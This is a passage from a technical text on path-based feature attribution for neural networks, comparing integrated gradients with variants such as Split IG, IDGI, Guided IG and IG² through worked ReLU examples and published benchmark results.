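Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with average or blurred values and measured how fast the logit of the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement values were also blurred.

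That last result suggests that the test favours baselines that represent a missing pixel the same way the test does. In a second test, they removed a box around the centre of mass of the attributions. All the baselines scored about the same, only slightly better than random attributions. Objects tend to be near the centre of a photograph, so the centre of mass of even a random map is often in the right area.

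The comparison by Sturmfels and colleagues also mixes the effect of the baseline with numerical error, because it used 500 samples for every method, although constant baselines tend to need fewer samples than distributions. Using the exact sum on a small enough piecewise affine network could remove the integration error for each baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline, and Zhuo and Ge wrote four years later that there was still no consensus.

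Hesse and colleagues trained small networks to predict ten-year survival from 118 medical attributes, with a penalty that encouraged the attributions to concentrate on few features. Expected Gradients, which uses training examples as baselines, needed about 32 of them to match gradient times input in a network without biases. With more than 32, Expected Gradients did slightly better, which they attribute partly to the fixed zero baseline of gradient times input.

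More recently, Niwarthana and colleagues explained their Parkinson's classifier using five healthy people's genotypes as baselines and measured how much the ranks of the top 100 genetic variants changed. The variance was 68,400 for integrated gradients and 21,300 for Expected Gradients, or standard deviations of about 262 and 146 places in a ranking of 1,654 variants. Random ranks would have a variance of about 228,000.

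Some of this instability probably comes from the input-minus-baseline factor rather than from the regions. On average, a person in the study differed from the baseline at 612 variants. The straight path gives zero attribution to the other 1,042 or so, and using a different healthy person as the baseline would leave a different set unchanged. Comparing the average gradients as well as the attributions would help separate the two effects.

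Expected Gradients gave steadier rankings than integrated gradients but did not clearly identify more important variants. When Niwarthana and colleagues reset the highest-ranked variants one at a time, Expected Gradients scored 0.45 and integrated gradients 0.48, where lower is better, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study had only 217 participants. Because the network contains attention, the exact segment sum could not be used to measure how much of the variation was numerical error.

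## Should every segment of the path count towards the attribution?

Even with a fixed baseline and no numerical error, researchers disagree about whether the segment sum gives the right answer. The sum weights each region by the share of the path inside it, whether or not the output changes there. On many image classifiers, the logit rises over the first part of the path and then stays almost level. Critics argue that gradients from this saturated part add noise and should count for little or nothing. Walker and colleagues reason that if moving along the path doesn't raise the output, the gradients there are not important to the decision.

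The argument for counting every segment is that the attributions must include them all to account for the whole change in output and satisfy the axioms.

### What a flat output means

On a segment with gradient w, the output changes at the rate w·(x − x') as α increases. The output is therefore constant when w·(x − x') = 0, even if w is not 0. For example, if the gradient is (1, −2) and x − x' is (2, 1), x₁ adds 2 per unit of α and x₂ subtracts 2, so the two effects cancel.

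Consider the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). Over the first half of the path the gradient is (1, 0) and the output rises from 0 to 1. Over the second half the gradient is (1, −2) and the output stays at 1. The segment contributions are (1, 0) and (1, −1), so the attributions are (2, −1).

The −1 for x₂ comes entirely from the flat half, but it describes a real effect, since raising x₂ from 0 to 1 at x₁ = 2 lowers f from 2 to 1. The function is also a sum of one term in x₁ and one term in x₂. For such a function, any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy must attribute to each feature the change in its own term, which here gives (2, −1).

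### Splitting the path where the output levels off

*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the saturated part of the path contributes. Its method, Split IG, cuts the path at the first point where the output reaches a set share of its total change, such as 90%, and integrates the two parts separately. By completeness, the attributions from before the cut then sum to 90% of the change, and those from after it sum to 10%.

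They explained logits for 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using a zero baseline and a right sum with 200 steps. The table shows the total absolute attribution from the right part divided by that from the left, averaged over the photographs.

| Network | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold | Share of path after the 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 2.54 | 2.13 | 1.60 | 72% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.07 | 62% |
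| VGG-19 | 1.82 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 51% |

The right part of the path had larger attributions than the left part in eight of the nine cases. With a 99% threshold, the right part accounts for only 1% of the change in output, yet on Inception-v3 its attributions were 1.6 times as large as the left part's.

Length explains some of this. On Inception-v3, the right part is about 2.6 times as long as the left at the 90% threshold, close to the ratio of 2.54. On VGG-19, the two parts are about equally long, so length explains little. Averaging ratios also gives a lot of weight to photographs with a very short left part.

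Large attributions after the cut are not necessarily noise. In the example above, the 90% cut comes at α = 0.45. The attributions are (0.9, 0) before the cut and (1.1, −1) after it. In total absolute value, those after the cut are 2.3 times as large, although every contribution reflects a real effect.

The output may not be flat on the right part either, because it can overshoot the threshold and come back. The logits of all three networks are piecewise affine, so one could use the exact sum to locate each cut precisely and measure how much the output changes after it.

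Miglani and colleagues found better evidence of noise by setting pixels to zero, starting from either the top or the bottom of the ranking. They measured the area between the two output curves, which is zero if the order makes no difference. On Inception-v3, the left part of the path scored 0.284, the full path 0.249 and the right part 0.157. The scores ranked the same way on the other networks. The left part's attributions also changed least, relative to their size, under small random perturbations of the image.

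These results suggest that the left part ranks pixels better than the full path, though its advantage was only 11–17%. The right part still scored well above zero, so it also contains information about which pixels matter. The test also depends only on the ranking. In the example, the left part and the full path both rank x₁ first, but only the full path shows that x₂ lowers the output.

Keeping only the left part of the path omits some of the total attribution. It also breaks linearity, because the cutoff depends on f. Explaining the probability instead of the logit can reduce saturated gradients without breaking any axiom. Miglani and colleagues note that softmax multiplies the target logit's gradient by p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the probability p is close to 1. Switching to the probability doesn't help when p levels off at a middling value.

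### Weighting segments by the change in output

On a ReLU network, Walker and colleagues' Integrated Decision Gradients multiplies each segment's contribution by the output's slope along the path, sₖ = wₖ·(x − x'), so a segment where the output is flat adds nothing to the attribution.

The method can violate completeness even when the output never falls, although Walker and colleagues claim that it satisfies completeness in that case. Its attributions add up to Σₖ (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)sₖ², whereas the change in output is Σₖ (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)sₖ. For f(x) = 2x between 0 and 1, the attribution is 4 and the output changes by 2. The method also violates linearity, because doubling a network's output quadruples the attributions.

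The weighting can also reverse signs. In the earlier example with three ReLUs, x₁ lowers the output by 0.5 on the second segment. The slope there is −2, so the weighted contribution is +1. The full attributions become (7, 14) instead of (0.5, 2).

In tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers, the method beat integrated gradients, the left part of Split IG, and two curved-path methods in all twelve comparisons. On ResNet101, its insertion score was 0.592, compared with 0.498 for integrated gradients and 0.535 for the left part. In a separate comparison, more than half of the gain in insertion score came from adaptive sampling.

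Insertion scores are higher for rankings that make the classifier's confidence rise quickly, and the method gives most weight to gradients where the output rises quickly. Because the score depends only on the ranking, it doesn't fall when the attributions add up to the wrong total.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, keep completeness by directly dividing each step's change in output among the features. Feature i receives the share gᵢ²/‖g‖², where g is the gradient. Flat steps again add nothing. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x') with any number of steps, so the completeness gap can't be used to check whether there were enough steps.

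As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the method gives up linearity. It also ignores how far each feature moved. For f = x₁ + x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), it gives each feature 1/2, although x₂ hasn't changed. This lets black pixels receive credit with a black baseline, but the attribution no longer divides the change in output among only the features that changed. The attribution also depends on the choice of units, so measuring x₁ in units a tenth as large would cut its share from 50% to about 1%.

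In the example with three ReLUs, IDGI gives about (−0.25, 2.75), so the attribution to x₁ changes sign. On each segment, IDGI gives every feature with a non-zero gradient a contribution of the same sign as the change in output, so it can't show two features pushing the output in opposite directions there.

Yang and colleagues applied IDGI to three path methods on 11 ImageNet classifiers, and it improved every score they measured. With integrated gradients on InceptionV3, the insertion score rose from 0.348 to 0.478. Localisation, which measures how well the highest attributions match the annotated object, also improved, but it is an uncertain test of an explanation because an accurate map of a classifier that relies on the background would score badly.

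Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, found the opposite localisation result, with IDGI scoring below integrated gradients on all six of their networks (0.021 against 0.078 on ResNet101, for example). Yang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each image, while Myana and colleagues averaged over fixed thresholds. Squaring the gradients concentrates a map on a few pixels, which probably leaves too few above the fixed thresholds to cover an object.

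The method that Myana and colleagues propose also divides up the change in output, but with smoother weights. Feature i's share is

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

A small temperature τ concentrates the credit on the features with the largest gradients, and a large τ spreads it almost evenly. The shares add up to 1, so completeness holds. The dummy axiom fails because a feature with zero gradient everywhere still has exp(0) = 1 in the numerator of its share and so receives part of every change.

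On the function x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5), the methods give these results:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Properties given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −1 | 1 | |
| Split IG, left part at 90% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | Completeness, linearity |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 2 | 0 | 2 | Completeness, linearity |
| IDGI | 1 | 0 | 1 | Linearity, zero for unchanged features |
| Entropy-regularised, τ = 3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 | Linearity, dummy, zero for unchanged features |

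The entropy-regularised method gives x₂ a positive attribution of 0.42, although x₂ never raises the output.

Its main advertised advantage is stability. Myana and colleagues report that it was about 55 times more stable than the next-best method on ImageNet, averaged over three measures. Two of these measures don't adjust for the size of the attributions, so they favour methods that spread small values over many pixels. On one of those two, the largest change under small perturbations, it was 31 to 200 times more stable, depending on the network. On the measure that adjusts for size, it was 1.4 to 13 times more stable.

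Their noise score has a similar bias. It keeps improving as τ grows, even though the weights approach a uniform map with no information about individual features. Myana and colleagues warn against using the score alone, and they chose τ = 3 partly because fidelity and localisation peak near that value. On fidelity tests, which use only the ranking, the method beat the strongest alternatives by an average of just 0.44%.

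They also prove that the part of the instability caused by changing weights is bounded by a term proportional to 1/τ. The proof assumes a Lipschitz gradient. For ReLU networks, they apply the proof to a smoothed copy, but the bound grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks.

### Taking a different path

Curved paths can avoid saturated stretches without reweighting anything. According to Yang and colleagues, Guided IG looks for the path that minimises

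Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂f/∂γᵢ × dγᵢ/dα| dα,

where γ(α) is the point of the path at α. This is the total size of all contributions before any cancel, so a stretch where large effects offset each other is expensive. In practice, the method builds the path step by step, moving the features with the smallest partial derivatives first. Completeness survives because Guided IG is still a path method, but linearity generally fails because the path depends on f.

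Changing the path helps separate real opposing effects from effects that exist only along the straight line. The function x₁ − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) has a separate term for each feature, so every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives the attributions (2, −1), and Guided IG can't remove the −1.

By contrast, the steep-ramp function from earlier has attributions of 100 and −100 on the straight path but 0.01 and −0.01 on the path that changes x₁ first and then x₂, because that path leaves the ramp almost at once. The critics are right about this function, since its large attributions come from following one narrow ramp. Comparing attributions from several paths is therefore more informative than discarding every flat segment.

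Results for Guided IG depend heavily on the test. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, it had a higher insertion score than integrated gradients on eight of 11 networks. On another test, which tracks accuracy as the highest-ranked pixels return to a blurred photograph, it beat integrated gradients on only two. Walker and colleagues, who used different networks and step counts, found that it improved both kinds of score on all three of their networks.

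Zhuo and Ge say saturation occurs because the path's direction differs from the gradient's. Their method, IG², follows the steps of the search that produces its baseline, so the path moves in directions that change the network's hidden representation quickly. They claim that IG² satisfies completeness, dummy, symmetry and implementation invariance, but do not claim linearity.

On a ReLU network, such a path can run along a boundary between linear regions, a problem that smaller steps don't solve. Zhuo and Ge illustrate IG² with max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3). The straight path from (0, 0) attributes nothing to x₂, because x₁ is larger than x₂ − 1 everywhere on that path. Their search instead lowers x₁ until the two terms are equal, then follows the boundary between them to about (0, 1). With finite steps, it zigzags across the boundary, lowering x₁ and x₂ in turn.

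Their formula uses the gradient at one end of each step for the whole step, even when the step crosses the boundary. As the steps shrink, the attributions approach (3, 2), which add up to 5, but the output changes by only 3. Cutting every step at the boundary makes the attributions add up to 3, but how that total is split between the inputs then depends on where the zigzag crosses the boundary. For example, a step size of 0.4 gives (2, 1), and 0.3 gives (1.6, 1.4).

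On ImageNet, IG² scored 0.805 for locating the object, against 0.536 for integrated gradients and 0.599 for Guided IG. In a deletion test, where lower is better, IG² scored 0.115 and integrated gradients 0.205. Expected Gradients, which uses straight paths from training images, scored 0.116, so on this test the curved path did little better than straight paths from a better set of baselines. The test may also favour IG², because its path already changes the pixels that quickly weaken the network's prediction.

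### Should regions far from the input matter?

All these methods still use gradients from points far from the input. A stricter objection is that an explanation of f(x) should depend only on the affine function the network applies at x.

Integrated gradients doesn't meet this standard. In the example with three ReLUs, the inputs (2, 1) and (0.8, 1) lie in the same region, where the network is x₁ + 6x₂ − 5.5. With baseline (0, 0), the attribution to x₁ is 0.5 at the first input and about −0.03 at the second. The sign changes even though raising x₁ raises the output everywhere in that region.

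Srinivas and Fleuret prove that this kind of local dependence conflicts with completeness. They consider piecewise linear functions and attribution maps with one number per input feature. Local dependence requires the map to be determined, within a region, by that region's w and b alone. Completeness has a broad meaning here: it must be possible to calculate f(x) from the map and x. An affine function of n features has n + 1 parameters, but the map has only n entries. Different affine functions must therefore share a map, and no formula can recover the output of both. (Strictly, this counting argument needs the map to depend continuously on the parameters.)

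The gradient at x satisfies only local dependence, and integrated gradients satisfies only completeness. The full-gradient decomposition satisfies both because its bias terms give it more than n numbers.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) raise another objection to completeness in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that complete and linear attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour, such as how the output responds to small changes near x and whether the model relies on a spurious feature. The proof assumes that the model belongs to a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

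A small change to the running example shows how this can happen with integrated gradients. Add the term

5·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 10·ReLU(x₁ − 1.5).

This term is zero at both x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 2, so by completeness, dummy and linearity the attributions stay at (0.5, 2). But its slope at x₁ = 2 is −5, which changes the gradient at the input from (1, 6) to (−4, 6). Someone who sees only the attributions can't tell whether a slight increase in x₁ would raise or lower the output. Computing the gradient or running the network on a slightly changed input answers that question. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, since repeated evaluations of the model can then outperform more complicated attribution methods.

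Integrated gradients is meant to divide the change from f(x') to f(x) among the features. The regions between the two inputs are relevant to this task because the output changes there, so the theorem doesn't show that the method fails at it. The gradient at x instead measures the effect of very small changes to x.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with an output that is flat for a simpler reason. Its example is f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), with baseline (−1, −1) and input (0, 0). The ReLU's input rises from −4 to −2, so the unit stays off along the whole path, and the gradient at the input and the integrated gradients are both (0, 0). Yet raising x₁ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1, so the network does use x₁.

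The output is zero along the whole path, and no feature changes it at any point there. Attributions of zero therefore correctly divide a change of zero, although Pramanik and colleagues present this as a failure of integrated gradients. The attributions just don't show what would happen if x₁ moved beyond the path.

Pramanik and colleagues propose adding second derivatives and a masking test for language models. In this example the second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero, and masking a feature by setting it to zero changes nothing. Replacing ReLU with softplus doesn't make the second derivatives much more informative, because with β = 1 the second derivative of softplus is always smaller than its slope.

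The path has to reach the region where the unit is on. For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2.1, 0), integrated gradients attributes the full output change of 0.1 to x₁.
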